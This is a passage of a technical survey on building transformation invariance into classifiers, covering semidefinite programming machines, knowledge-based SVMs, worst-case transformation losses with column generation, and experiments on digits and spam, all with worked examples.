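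Each entry of G is a linear function of w plus a constant, so the training problem is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose constraints require matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. Standard solvers take a linear objective, so Graepel and Herbrich minimise a new variable s instead of ‖w‖² and require s ≥ ‖w‖², which they also write as a condition on a matrix. If the polynomial has degree 0, G is the single number y(w·x) − 1, and the machine is an ordinary SVM.

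Graepel, Herbrich and colleagues point out in *Semidefinite Programming by Perceptron Learning* that every semidefinite program is a linear program with infinitely many constraints, one for every vector. Here the vector (1, θ) gives the margin constraint at θ.

### Straight trajectories

If the trajectory is the straight line x + θt and θ may take any value, then q is zero, and so is the bottom-right entry of G. The product of the diagonal entries is then 0, and the square of ½y(w·t) can't exceed it, so w·t = 0. The same result follows without the matrix, because the score changes at a constant rate along a straight line, and if that rate isn't zero, the score eventually falls below any limit.

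The tangent penalty μ(w·t)² discourages a nonzero slope along t, whereas the constraint forbids it. For the single point x = (2, 1), the machine finds the same w as a plain SVM, (0.4, 0.2), which is already orthogonal to t.

Under an absolute rule, each independent tangent vector removes one dimension from the set of allowed weight vectors. In the plane, two examples with non-parallel tangent vectors leave only w = 0, which gives every input a score of zero. For images of 256 pixels, 256 independent tangent vectors have the same effect, and USPS has far more training digits than that.

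Some invariances impose constraints that no classifier can satisfy, even for a single example. If the designer allows brightness changes, which multiply every pixel by 1 + θ, the trajectory is x + θx and the tangent vector is x. The classifier would then need w·x to be both zero and at least 1. This impossibility is reasonable, since θ = −1 turns the image blank.

Limiting θ to a segment removes both problems. On a segment, a score that changes at a constant rate is lowest at one of the two ends, so requiring a margin at every point is the same as adding two virtual examples, one at each end. The new method therefore offers something beyond virtual examples only if it accounts for the trajectory's curvature. Graepel and Herbrich (2007) argue for doing so in their patent *Invariant pattern recognition*, where they describe linear approximations of invariances as substantially inaccurate in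 most circumstances.

### A rotation needs limits

For the rotating point (2, 1), the second-order approximation is

x̃(θ) = (2, 1) + θ(−1, 2) − θ²(1, ½),

so q = −½x. The top-left entry of G is at least 0 only if w·x ≥ 1. The bottom-right entry is −½(w·x), which is at least 0 only if w·x ≤ 0. No w satisfies both, so the problem has no solution if θ can take any value.

The problem remains with exact rotations. Rotating x by 180 degrees takes it to (−2, −1), where a linear classifier without a constant term gives the opposite score. Adding a constant b doesn't help once both classes have examples, because the average score over a full circle around the origin is b. So b would have to be at least 1 for the positive class and at most −1 for the negative class.

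Graepel and Herbrich therefore restrict θ to a segment from −τ to τ, using a substitution that Nesterov's theory supplies. They replace θ by τ(z² − 1)/(z² + 1). As z runs over all real numbers, this expression stays between −τ and τ. Multiplying p by (z² + 1)², which is always positive, gives another polynomial, and p is non-negative on the segment exactly when the new polynomial is non-negative for every z. For a quadratic p with coefficients p₀, p₁ and p₂, the new polynomial is

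p(−τ) + 2(p₀ − τ²p₂)z² + p(τ)z⁴.

It is nowhere negative under three conditions:

1. p(−τ) ≥ 0.
2. p(τ) ≥ 0.
3. p₀ − τ²p₂ + √(p(−τ)·p(τ)) ≥ 0.

Virtual examples at the ends of the segment would add the first two constraints. The last one rules out a dip between the ends. Restricting the trajectory to a segment doubles the degree of the polynomial, so a quadratic trajectory needs a 3×3 matrix instead of a 2×2 one.

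With τ set to 20 degrees, the rotation problem has the solution w = (0.43, 0.21), which matches the solution of the SVM trained on copies at −20 and +20 degrees to two decimal places. The third condition changes nothing here because the score doesn't dip between the ends of the arc. It matters when the score curves the other way.

### Truly virtual support vectors

Take a trajectory that does curve the other way, with label +1 and no limit on θ:

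x̃(θ) = (θ − 1, 3 − 4θ + 2θ²).

This is a parabola that comes closest to the origin at (0, 1), when θ = 1. The weight vector w = (0, 1) gives it the score 3 − 4θ + 2θ², which falls from 3 at θ = 0 to 1 at θ = 1 and rises back to 3 at θ = 2. Checking only the copies at θ = 0 and θ = 2 would not reveal that the curve touches the margin between them.

Training on only those two copies, (−1, 3) and (1, 3), gives a worse classifier. The shortest w that gives both a score of 1 is (0, ⅓), but it gives the point at θ = 1 a score of only ⅓, well inside the margin. The matrix for this w has rows (0, −⅔) and (−⅔, ⅔). The product of its diagonal entries is 0, which is less than the square of the off-diagonal entry, so the matrix has a negative eigenvalue and violates the machine's constraint. In the patent's example, which uses a training point and several copies of it, part of the curve between two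 neighbouring points also enters the margin.

The semidefinite programming machine finds w = (0, 1). The point (0, 1) on the curve must score at least 1, so the second entry of w must be at least 1, and (0, 1) is the shortest vector that meets this condition. The matrix for this w has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2) and eigenvalues 0 and 4.

The zero eigenvalue also shows which point on the curve determined the solution. Instead of the SVM's single weight α, each example here has three weights, α, β and γ, and the solution is

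w = Σ yᵢ(αᵢxᵢ + βᵢtᵢ + γᵢqᵢ).

The weights form a second matrix M, with rows (α, β) and (β, γ), and at the optimum the product of G and M is zero. This has two consequences:

- If the score stays above 1 and rises towards both ends of the curve, G has two positive eigenvalues. M must then be zero, and the example drops out of the sum.
- If the score touches 1 at a single value θ*, G multiplied by the vector (1, θ*) is zero. M must then be a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, θ*) and (θ*, θ*²), so β = αθ* and γ = αθ*². The example's contribution becomes α(x + θ*t + θ*²q), which is α times one point on its trajectory.

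In the example, G multiplied by (1, 1) is zero, so θ* = 1. The point on the trajectory at θ* is (−1, 3) + (1, −4) + (0, 2) = (0, 1), which equals w when α = 1.

As in an SVM, the solution is therefore a weighted sum of a few points, but here the points lie on the trajectories and the optimization determines where. Graepel and Herbrich call these points "truly virtual" support vectors because nobody put them in the training set. The virtual support vector method can use only transformations that the designer chose in advance. On a segment, one trajectory can supply two such points, as the rotating point (2, 1) does with its two ends.

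How well copies approximate the exact constraint depends on their spacing. If two copies a distance h apart have the same score, a quadratic score dips below that level by p₂(h/2)² between them. In the example, p₂ and h are both 2, so the dip is 2. Halving the spacing divides the dip by four, so with a single transformation, a few closely spaced copies can come near the exact constraint.

### The experiments on digits

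Graepel and Herbrich first illustrated the method with ten USPS images of the digits 1 and 9. They reduced each image to two features, the average brightness of its top half and of its bottom half. The machine separated the ten trajectories over rotations of up to 20 degrees, and the support vector it found was a point they had not supplied.

For the main experiment, they used all 256 pixels and all 45 pairs of digits. For each pair they drew 50 training sets of 20 images and measured the error on independent test sets of 250. They rotated the digits of one class by −10 degrees and those of the other by +10. They compared the semidefinite programming machine with a plain SVM and with an SVM trained on the plain SVM's support vectors and copies of them rotated by 10 degrees either way. They made these copies with the same second-order approximation to rotation that the semidefinite programming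 machine used.

The machine had clearly lower errors than the plain SVM and slightly lower errors than the virtual support vector method. Graepel and Herbrich plot the results with one dot for each pair of digits and give no average error rates.

The rotations probably account for some of the gain over the plain SVM. Graepel and Herbrich don't specify whether they rotated the training images, the test images or both. If they rotated only the training digits, a plain SVM could learn to separate the classes partly by their tilt and then misclassify upright test digits. If they rotated only the test digits, it would face rotations it had not been trained on. Either design favours a classifier that already allows for rotation.

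The comparison with virtual support vectors is more informative, and there the gap is small. Graepel and Herbrich suggest that it could arise because the virtual method selects examples in advance and can leave out one whose rotated copy matters, like point C in the earlier three-point example. Training an SVM on all 20 images and their 40 rotated copies would have tested this explanation with very little extra computing, but they don't report doing this.

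The spacing of the copies also suggests that the exact constraint could add little. With copies at −10, 0 and +10 degrees, half the spacing is 5 degrees, or 0.087 radians, so a dip of 0.1 between neighbouring copies would need a p₂ of about 13. Graepel and Herbrich tested only rotation. They expect a larger advantage when several transformations act at once, because in many dimensions most of a set's volume lies near its boundary.

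### What limits the method

The guarantee applies to the approximate trajectory, which becomes less accurate as the range of angles grows. For the point (2, 1) rotated by 20 degrees, the straight-line approximation is 0.14 from the true position and the second-order one only 0.016. At 60 degrees the errors are 1.19 and 0.42, so a classifier could be right on the whole approximate curve and wrong on the real one. A polynomial of higher degree stays accurate over a wider range but needs a larger matrix. For a point in the plane, the designer could avoid the approximation, because the score is a combination of a sine and a cosine, and Nesterov's description also covers non-negative trigonometric polynomials. A rotated image has no such short formula, since the brightness of each pixel depends on the ink that moves under it.

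Several transformations at once weaken the theory. With D parameters, the second-order approximation leads to a matrix with D + 1 rows and columns. Six transformations need a 7×7 matrix, instead of the 15,625 copies on a grid with five settings of each. A matrix without negative eigenvalues still guarantees a non-negative polynomial, but the reverse no longer holds in general. A standard example is

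1 + a²b⁴ + a⁴b² − 3a²b²,

which is never negative but isn't a sum of squares, so no suitable matrix exists for it. For plain quadratics the reverse does hold with any number of parameters. But a quadratic without limits on its parameters has the problem that the rotation showed, and limiting them raises the degree. The machine then demands more than it needs to. It may reject a weight vector that is correct on the whole set, but it never accepts one that is wrong on the approximate trajectories.

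Using kernels takes a lot of computation. The curve then lies in feature space, so the kernel has to be differentiated along the transformation. Graepel and Herbrich calculate that, even for a second-order approximation, computing the kernel matrix's entries exactly takes time proportional to n⁴, where n is the number of inputs. For 256 pixels, n⁴ is about 4.3 billion, and doubling the width and height of the image would multiply it by 256. They conclude that an efficient approximation is necessary and leave finding one as an open question. The patent mentions the simpler route of computing a fixed list of nonlinear features from each image and training the linear machine on those, which works only if the list is short enough to write out.

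The published formulation also assumes that a linear classifier can separate all the trajectories. Twenty images of 256 pixels usually satisfy this, but large collections of handwriting seldom do. Adding a variable ξ ≥ 0 to the top-left entry of G and a penalty on ξ to the objective relaxes the assumption. The smallest ξ that satisfies the constraint is the hinge loss at the worst point of the trajectory, consistent with Teo and colleagues' observation that the method is an instance of their more general loss.

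Researchers disagree about whether the method can handle large data sets. Graepel and Herbrich expected modern solvers to cope with 100,000 to a million examples, because the constraints consist of many small, separate matrices. Teo and colleagues were more pessimistic. They estimated that computing time grows faster than the cube of the number of examples, so a hundred times as many examples would take more than a million times as long. They also objected that the method requires polynomial trajectories, which excludes edits to a word and most other discrete changes. Neither group published a large-scale test of the semidefinite machine.

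Graepel and colleagues tried a simpler solver based on the perceptron. This learning algorithm repeatedly looks for a violated constraint and corrects the current solution to fit it. Their version finds a violated constraint by finding a vector for which the matrix gives a negative value. On a standard test problem from graph theory, their program took about 60 hours to come within 1% of the best value, while an existing solver finished in under 12 seconds. They still recommended the approach for invariant pattern recognition when any weight vector that classifies all the trajectories correctly is enough, even if its margin isn't the widest.

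### Whole regions from an expert's rules

A year before the semidefinite machine, *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers* (Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik, 2002) also replaced single training points with infinite sets. These sets are polyhedra, regions with flat faces, defined by an expert's rules instead of by transformations of a training example. If the inequalities Rx ≤ r describe a region of the positive class, the classifier must satisfy w·x + b ≥ 1 at every point in it. This requirement holds exactly when there is a list u of non-negative numbers, one for each face, with w = −Rᵀu and b ≥ 1 + r·u. These conditions are linear, so training is a linear program, which is much easier to solve than a semidefinite one, and it needs no Taylor approximation. Polyhedra can also be used for the semidefinite machine's second-order curve. Between −τ and τ, the curve lies inside the triangle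 with corners x̃(−τ), x̃(τ) and x − τ²q, so three linear constraints, one for each corner, are enough to keep it outside the margin. These constraints are sometimes stricter than necessary, because the triangle also contains points that no permitted transformation produces.

Fung and colleagues tested the approach on predicting whether breast cancer would return within 60 months. One of the doctors' rules predicts recurrence if the cancer has spread to at least five lymph nodes and the tumour measures at least 4 centimetres. If neither feature has a negative weight, the lowest score in that region is at its corner, (5, 4), so a single inequality covers every patient the rule applies to. The other rule predicts no recurrence for patients with no affected nodes and a tumour of at most 1.9 centimetres. Applied directly, the two rules decided only 32 of 110 cases and got 22 right. A classifier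 trained on the two regions, without any patient data, classified 66.4% of all patients correctly, compared with 66.2% for a standard SVM trained on the data. In a second test, on recognising the DNA sequences that precede genes, 14 rules reduced the errors from 9 to 5 out of 106. A neural network that used prior rules made 4 errors, so the methods differed by only a few sequences.

*Knowledge-Based Nonlinear Kernel Classifiers* (Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik, 2003) later extended the approach to SVMs with nonlinear kernels. *Knowledge-based semidefinite linear programming classifiers* (2006) replaces the polyhedra with ellipsoids, which makes the training problem a semidefinite program, as it is for Graepel and Herbrich's trajectories.

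## Training on the worst transformation with a convex loss

The semidefinite programming machine needs a polynomial trajectory, and the knowledge-based SVM needs a region with flat faces. The set of emails a spammer can produce by changing any ten words fits neither description. In 2007 Teo and colleagues avoided both restrictions by putting the invariance into the loss. For each training example, their loss counts only the transformed copy on which the current classifier does worst. The designer can allow any set of transformations, provided that a program can find the worst copy.

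### The worst-case loss

The method works for any number of labels. The classifier computes a score f(x, y) for each label y and predicts the label with the highest score. Let y be the correct label of x, let y′ be any label, and let s be a transformation in the set S that the designer allows for this example. The loss is

ℓ = maximum over s and y′ of Γ(y, y′)·[f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y)] + Δ(y, y′, s).

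Δ is the penalty for answering y′ when the correct label is y, and Γ is a non-negative weight. In their experiments, Teo and colleagues set Γ to 1 and Δ to 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one. For a wrong y′, the expression is then the amount by which the correct label's score falls short of the score of y′ plus 1. The loss can't be negative, because it is a maximum over y′ and y′ = y gives zero.

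Suppose an image of a 4 has only two allowed transformations, and the labels 4, 7 and 9 are the only ones with high scores:

| Version | Score for 4 | Score for 7 | Score for 9 | Largest value of the expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Rotated by 10 degrees | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 (for 9) |
| Shifted by two pixels | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 (for 7) |

The loss is 1.2, from the shifted copy that the classifier takes for a 7. An average over the three versions would be 0.63.

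With two labels, +1 and −1, we can set f(x, y) = ½y·f(x), and the loss becomes the ordinary hinge loss at the worst transformation. For the point (2, 1) with rotations of up to 20 degrees and w = (1, −1), the worst rotation is +20 degrees and the loss is 1.09. Training minimises the average loss over the examples plus (λ/2)‖w‖².

Because Δ can depend on s, the designer can make it smaller for mistakes on extreme copies, such as badly over-exposed photographs. A smaller Δ reduces the margin that the classifier has to keep, but every extra point by which a wrong label outscores the correct one still adds a full point of loss. If a wrong label scores 2 points more than the correct one, the loss is 2.1 when Δ = 0.1, compared with 3 when Δ = 1. Joachims, Finley and Yu, in *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, call this margin rescaling. They contrast it with slack rescaling, which multiplies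 the whole violation by Δ and would give a loss of 0.3 when Δ = 0.1. Teo and colleagues let Γ depend only on the labels. If Γ also depended on the transformation, their method could apply slack rescaling to extreme copies, and the two proofs that follow would still work.

### Why the loss is convex

A convex function has no local minimum that is worse than its global one, so an optimizer can't get stuck at a poor solution. The proof that the loss is convex in w has two steps:

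1. Fix one transformation s and one label y′. The score is f(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of features, so the expression inside the maximum is w·v + Δ, with v = Γ·[φ(s(x), y′) − φ(s(x), y)]. This is a linear function of w plus a constant. A complicated transformation changes the numbers in v but not the form of the function.
2. The loss is the maximum of all these functions. Take two weight vectors and the point halfway between them, and suppose that some pair (s, y′) attains the maximum at the halfway point. The value of this pair there is the average of its values at the two ends. At each end, the loss is at least as large as the value of the pair. The loss at the halfway point is therefore at most the average of the losses at the ends. The same argument works for any other point between them, which is the definition of convexity.

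The proof holds for any S, including infinite, discrete or oddly shaped ones, but it requires the score to be linear in the parameters. Kernel classifiers meet this condition because they are linear in feature space, but neural networks with hidden layers don't. For instance, a network might multiply its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v, giving the score u·v·x. For x = 1 with label +1, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a score of 1 and no loss. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the score is 0 and the loss is 1, so the loss isn't convex even without transformations.

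Training on virtual examples also gives a convex loss, since an average of convex functions is convex. The advantage of using the maximum is that a program that can find the worst copy can ignore all the others when it updates the classifier. Unless two pairs tie for worst, a tiny change in w leaves the worst pair unchanged, so the gradient of the loss is just the vector v for that pair.

### Why it bounds the worst-case error

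The designer ultimately cares about the cost of the classifier's actual predictions. Let C be the highest cost that any allowed transformation of x can cause. The loss is never smaller than C, and the proof again takes two steps:

1. Let s\* be the transformation that causes the cost C, and let y\* be the label that the classifier predicts for s\*(x). A predicted label has the highest score, so f(s\*(x), y\*) − f(s\*(x), y) is at least 0. Multiplying by Γ keeps it at least 0.
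2. The loss is a maximum over all pairs, so it is at least the value of the pair (s\*, y\*). That value is something non-negative plus Δ(y, y\*, s\*), which equals C.

With a cost of 1 for every mistake, a loss below 1 therefore proves that the classifier labels every allowed copy of that example correctly. The reverse doesn't hold. In the table, the rotated 4 has a positive loss although the classifier recognises it. The guarantee covers only the training examples and their copies, so we still have to measure the error on new images.

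### Adding only the most violated constraint

An SVM optimizer could treat every combination of example, transformation and wrong label as a separate constraint, but there are usually too many. With 500 digits, 21 versions of each and 9 wrong labels, there would be 94,500 constraints. An email with 100 different words has about 18 quadrillion versions in which ten of the word counts are each at one of their two limits.

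Column generation solves such problems by leaving out a constraint until the classifier violates it. Teo and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm for SVMs with complex outputs:

1. Start with w = 0 and an empty list of constraints for each example.
2. For the next example, run the search routine. It returns the transformation s\* and label y\* that give the largest value of the expression in the loss.
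3. Compare this value with the largest one among the constraints already in the example's list, or with zero if that is larger. If the new value is higher by more than a tolerance ε, add (s\*, y\*) to the list and solve the SVM problem again, using only the listed constraints.
4. Stop after a complete pass through the examples that adds nothing.

The method gets its name from the SVM's optimization problem, in which each constraint has its own weight α and its own column in a matrix, so adding a constraint adds a column.

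The final classifier is provably close to the best one. It minimises the objective under only some of the constraints, so the value it reaches can't be higher than the true minimum. Raising every example's loss by ε would satisfy all the missing constraints and raise the objective by ε, so the true minimum is at most ε above the value found.

Training on the worst transformation can work quickly, as the parabola (θ − 1, 3 − 4θ + 2θ²) shows. The semidefinite programming machine found w = (0, 1) for this curve. Suppose every point of the curve must score at least 1. The score is a quadratic function of θ, so the search routine only has to compute where it is lowest. At w = 0 all the points have the same score, so we can start with θ = 0.

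| Points in the list | Shortest w | Lowest score on the whole curve | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | (−0.10, 0.30) | 0.30 | θ = 1.08 |
| θ = 0 and 1.08 | (0.08, 0.98) | 0.98 | θ = 0.98 |
| θ = 0, 1.08 and 0.98 | (−0.02, 1.00) | 0.999 | θ = 1.01 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm would stop after the second row. The points it adds approach θ = 1, which determines the exact solution. It never has to build a matrix or solve a semidefinite program.

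### How many rounds it takes

Teo and colleagues observe that the pair (s, y′) can be treated as a single complicated label, so the convergence proofs for the existing algorithm still apply. Those proofs give a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² for a tolerance ε, and Teo and colleagues report that this can be improved to 1/ε. Reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 then takes ten times as many steps instead of a hundred.

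The version with a separate list for each example slows down on large training sets. Its lists typically grow in proportion to the number of examples, so each new SVM problem takes longer to solve. Joachims and colleagues instead keep one list for the whole training set. In each round, their algorithm finds the most violated constraint of every example and averages all of these into a single new constraint. They prove that it needs at most about

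log₂(Δ/(4R²C)) + 16R²C/ε

rounds, where Δ is the largest cost, C is 1/λ, and R is the largest distance between the feature vectors of the correct label and a wrong one. The number of examples doesn't appear. If R, C and Δ are all 1, a tolerance of 0.01 takes at most about 1,600 rounds for a thousand examples or a million, although each round has to run the search once per example. In their own tests the list usually stayed below a few hundred constraints.

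They also constructed an example in which the 1/ε rate can't be improved. There is one training example and infinitely many classes, each with its own weight. A constraint against one wrong class doesn't lower the scores of the others. After k constraints, the classifier still violates every remaining one by 1/(k + 1), so a tolerance of 0.01 requires 99 constraints. The speed of such algorithms in practice had led to a conjecture that better rates were possible in general. Zhang, Saha and Vishwanathan (2010) disproved it in *Lower Bounds on Rate of Convergence of Cutting Plane Methods*, with counterexamples that include ordinary linear SVMs.

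### One example at a time

Teo and colleagues also adapted Pegasos, an online algorithm that keeps no list of constraints. At step t it takes one example, runs the search routine to find (s\*, y\*), and updates

w ← (1 − 1/t)·w + (Γ/(λt))·[φ(s\*(x), y) − φ(s\*(x), y\*)].

The first term comes from the penalty on ‖w‖² and shrinks w. The second raises the score of the correct label on the worst copy and lowers the score of the wrong one. If w is then longer than √(2R₀/λ), where R₀ is the value of the objective at w = 0, the algorithm scales it back to that length. The best w can't be longer, because its penalty alone would exceed R₀.

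For the point (2, 1), take w = (1, −1), λ = 0.1 and t = 10. A plain SVM has no loss on this point, so its update only shrinks w to (0.9, −0.9), which still mislabels the copy at +20 degrees. The worst-case update also adds that copy, (1.54, 1.62), giving w = (2.44, 0.72). The copies at −20 and +20 degrees then score 5.60 and 4.92, so one step corrects the mistake.

Over T steps, the average objective exceeds that of the best fixed classifier by at most G²(1 + ln T)/(2λT), where G bounds the length of the gradient. With G = 1 and λ = 0.01, this is about 0.006 after 100,000 steps. The bound doesn't depend on the number of examples, but it grows as λ shrinks, so fitting the data closely with a small λ takes more steps.

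### Earlier methods as special cases

If S contains only the identity, the loss is the ordinary hinge loss. If S contains every point on a polynomial trajectory and training must bring the loss to zero, the problem is the same as that of the semidefinite programming machine. Teo and colleagues thought their optimizer would probably be considerably faster than a semidefinite solver, but they didn't compare their running times.

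If the classifier must get every virtual example right by a margin of 1, using the maximum loss over an example's copies is equivalent to using the average, because both are zero exactly when every copy meets the margin. If the classifier may violate margins, the two objectives differ, because copies with no loss lower the average but not the maximum. For example, if a digit has 21 copies and only one has a loss, of 1.2, the average is about 0.06 and the maximum is 1.2.

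The virtual support vector method resembles column generation that stops early, because it adds copies only once and doesn't check whether the classifier violates their margins.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' 2005 method for uncertain data assumes that the true input may lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around the recorded one. It also fits this framework, because the worst point of an ellipsoid has a simple formula. Globerson and Roweis's method in *Nightmare at Test Time* fits too. It trains a classifier to withstand the deletion of a limited number of features, and its original form leads to a quadratic program with roughly ten million variables for MNIST.

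### Handwritten digits with few examples

Teo and colleagues also tried the worst-case loss in their MNIST experiment with 10 to 50 digits per class. In that experiment, an SVM trained on twenty transformed copies of each digit clearly beat a plain SVM. With so few transformations, the search routine could find the worst one by trying them all. All the SVMs used a Gaussian kernel.

The SVM with the worst-case loss also made significantly fewer errors than the plain SVM. Teo and colleagues plot the error rates without listing them, and they don't claim that the worst-case loss was more accurate than training on all copies. Its advantage was that the SVM had only about half as many support vectors as the one trained on all copies, so it would take about half as long to classify a new image. It still had more support vectors than the plain SVM.

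The saving follows from the dual problem, in which the optimizer chooses the weights α. When an SVM trains on all the copies, every copy inside the margin receives a weight and becomes a support vector. With the worst-case loss, all the copies of one example share a fixed total weight of 1/(λm), where m is the number of examples, and only copies that tie for the highest loss can receive any of it. If five copies of a digit violate the margin by different amounts, the SVM trained on all the copies has five support vectors from that digit, while the SVM trained with the worst-case loss has one.

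This experiment is a weak test of the method's main claimed advantage, its ability to handle sets too large to list, because a standard SVM can easily train on all the copies here. Teo and colleagues also left the virtual support vector method out of the comparison, although it was the established way to reduce the number of support vectors and they criticise it in the same paper.

### Spam emails with rescaled words

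The spam experiment uses a set of transformations too large to list. Teo and colleagues represent an email by its word counts and allow the sender to multiply up to K of these counts by factors between l and u. With l = 0 and u = 1, this includes deleting up to K words, as Globerson and Roweis allowed.

The worst transformation is easy to find because the classifier is linear in the word counts. Word j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the score for the correct label, where xⱼ is its count, and the contributions add up. The sender lowers the score most by multiplying a word's count by l if its contribution is positive and by u if it is negative. No intermediate factor lowers it further, because the score is linear in each factor. Since the drops also add up, the worst choice is the K words with the largest drops.

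The program sorts the contributions and compares the two ends of the sorted list K times. Suppose four words contribute 3, 1, −0.5 and −2, with K = 2, l = 0.5 and u = 1.5. The score is 1.5, so the hinge loss is 0.

1. Halving the contribution of 3 lowers the score by 1.5. Multiplying −2 by 1.5 lowers it by 1. The program halves the 3, and the score is 0.
2. The remaining candidates are the 1, whose halving would lower the score by 0.5, and the −2, which would lower it by 1. The program multiplies the −2, and the score is −1.0.

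The hinge loss has risen from 0 to 2. Checking every pair of words would give the same answer, but with 100 different words in an email and K = 10, there are about 17 trillion groups of ten to check. Sorting d words takes time proportional to d·log d.

Teo and colleagues used data from a 2006 spam-filtering competition, with 4,000 emails for training and 7,500 for testing. According to their preprint, the test emails came in three sets of 2,500, and the results are averages over these sets. They chose each method's settings on a separate collection of emails. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen spam email scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one.

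| Loss | Accuracy | AUC | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 74.75% | 83.63% | λ = 0.005 |
| Worst case over word deletion | 81.73% | 87.79% | λ = 0.1, K = 14 |
| Worst case over word scaling | 83.71% | 89.14% | λ = 0.01, K = 10, l = 0.5, u = 8 |

Training with the plain hinge loss leads to about 1,894 errors on 7,500 emails, compared with 1,370 for the deletion loss and 1,222 for the scaling loss. Teo and colleagues compared the deletion and scaling losses with the hinge loss using McNemar tests, which use only the emails that exactly one of the two classifiers gets wrong. In each comparison, a difference at least as large as the observed one would have a probability below 10⁻³² if the two classifiers were equally accurate. They report no such test between deletion and scaling, whose accuracies differ by about two percentage points.

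The best settings were l = 0.5 and u = 8. With l = 0.5, the sender can at most halve a word's count, so the best classifier never trained against the complete removal of a word. With u = 8, the sender can multiply a word's negative contribution by eight. In the four-word example, −2 would become −16 and −0.5 would become −4, and the score would fall from 1.5 to −16. A word with a negative contribution can lower the score by 14 times as much as an equally strong word with a positive one, so for a spam email the search would mostly repeat words that are typical of legitimate mail.

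However, multiplying a count of zero leaves it at zero, so the set doesn't include adding a word the email lacks. Teo and colleagues say that spammers often insert common words. Their classifier may resist this tactic anyway, because it has learned not to rely heavily on any one word, but the upper bound on the worst-case error doesn't cover it.

### When the search is only approximate

With a convex loss, the hard part is finding the worst transformation. Convexity requires the score to be linear in the parameters, whereas the sorting trick for spam requires it to be linear in the input. With a Gaussian kernel, training remains convex, but the effect of rescaling one word depends on the counts of the others, so sorting no longer finds the worst email and the designer has to accept an approximate search.

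Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, worked out how inexact search affects column generation. They were searching for the worst combination of labels, but their main distinction, between undergenerating and overgenerating searches, also applies to transformations. An undergenerating search covers only part of the set, while an overgenerating search covers a larger set that contains the original and is easier to handle.

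With an undergenerating search, the algorithm still stops after a limited number of rounds, but it may stop too early because the search misses some violated constraints. For the parabola, a routine that tries only θ = 0 and θ = 2 would return a loss of zero for w = (0, ⅓), although the true worst-case loss is ⅔. Because the search can underestimate the worst-case loss, the bound on the error fails. The objective is still convex if the routine always checks the same smaller set, since it is then a maximum of linear functions. It need not be convex if the routine climbs from a starting point to a local peak of the loss, because the peak it finds can change abruptly as w changes.

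Finley and Joachims show that part of the guarantee still holds if the search always reaches at least a fixed fraction ρ of the true maximum. The best value of the objective then lies in an interval that the program can compute at the end of training, and the interval narrows as ρ approaches 1. Many searches used in practice do not guarantee any such ρ.

With an overgenerating search, the classifier satisfies every real constraint to within ε. It also has to satisfy some unnecessary constraints, so it may have a smaller margin or a higher training loss than necessary. The spam search overgenerates because it allows an email to contain half an occurrence of a word, which is impossible in a real email. Allowing this lets it find the exact worst case over the larger set of emails. In experiments on assigning several labels to one input, Finley and Joachims found that overgenerating methods gave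 more robust classifiers than undergenerating ones.

### Putting the maximum into the features

Training with the worst-case loss produces a classifier for one set of labels, so a new task requires a new search over the transformations. *Convex Representation Learning for Generalized Invariance in Semi-Inner-Product Space* (Ma, Ganapathiraman and colleagues, 2020) instead builds the invariance into the features, so that a linear classifier can use them for any later task.

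Ma and colleagues started from a slope penalty like that of Chapelle and Schölkopf, which sums squared slopes and therefore fits into an ordinary kernel. They argue that when there are many or infinitely many invariances, the largest violation is a more sensible measure than the sum. For slopes of 1, 1, 1 and 3 along four transformations, the sum of squares is 12, while the squared maximum is 9 and depends only on the last. The maximum doesn't come from any inner product, so an ordinary kernel can't represent it. They instead use a more general space with a weaker form of inner product.

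Training a classifier directly in that space isn't convex in its coefficients. Ma and colleagues avoid this difficulty by computing a new feature vector for each input separately:

1. Approximate the original kernel by a finite list of features, so that an input x becomes a vector k.
2. Find the vector v that minimises ‖v‖² + max (v·g)², subject to v·k = 1. Here g runs over the vectors that represent the slopes along the transformations. This problem is convex and has one solution.
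3. Rescale v and use it as the new features of x.

Unlike the loss of Teo and colleagues, the feature-learning step uses no labels. It also measures slopes, so for rotations it controls the score only near each example, not over a whole range of angles.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test images for each pair. The transformations were rotation, scaling, and shifts left and up.

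| Method | Accuracy, 4 against 9 | Accuracy, 2 against 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Sum of squared slopes, built into the kernel | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| Largest slope, non-convex training | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| Largest slope, convex features | 97.8% | 98.9% |

All three invariant methods beat the SVM by 3 to 9 images out of 1,000. The sum of squares beat the maximum by two images on each pair. Ma and colleagues expected no advantage here and describe the experiment as a check that the optimization works. With only four transformations, there was little reason to prefer the maximum.

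They expected it to help more with mixup, a form of data augmentation that blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. Each proportion between 0 and 1 gives another requirement, so there are infinitely many. Their method searches for the worst proportion for each pair of images, whereas ordinary mixup draws proportions at random. On three image data sets with 500 or 1,000 training images, the learned features were more accurate in all 18 settings, by 0.35 to 2.19 percentage points. The standard deviations over ten runs were between about 1 and 3 points, so the consistency across settings is better evidence than any single gain. The comparison doesn't show whether the maximum or the learned features helped, because it changes both at once.

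## Random and worst-case transformations in neural network training

In a deep network, neither the average loss over copies nor the worst-case loss is convex, so training can settle at different solutions from different starting weights, with no guarantee that any of them is close to the best. Researchers have still used both objectives with deep networks. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) trained a network on randomly rotated and shifted photographs. It classified 91% of new photographs correctly after a random rotation and shift, but only 59% after the worst rotation and shift for each photograph.

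### Choosing the transformation at each step

Deep networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after every few examples. Random augmentation applies a random transformation, such as a rotation of 13 degrees, to each image before the network trains on it. This extra step hardly lengthens training. Averaged over the random choices, the gradient equals the gradient of the average loss over all the transformed images, so training minimises this average without listing them all.

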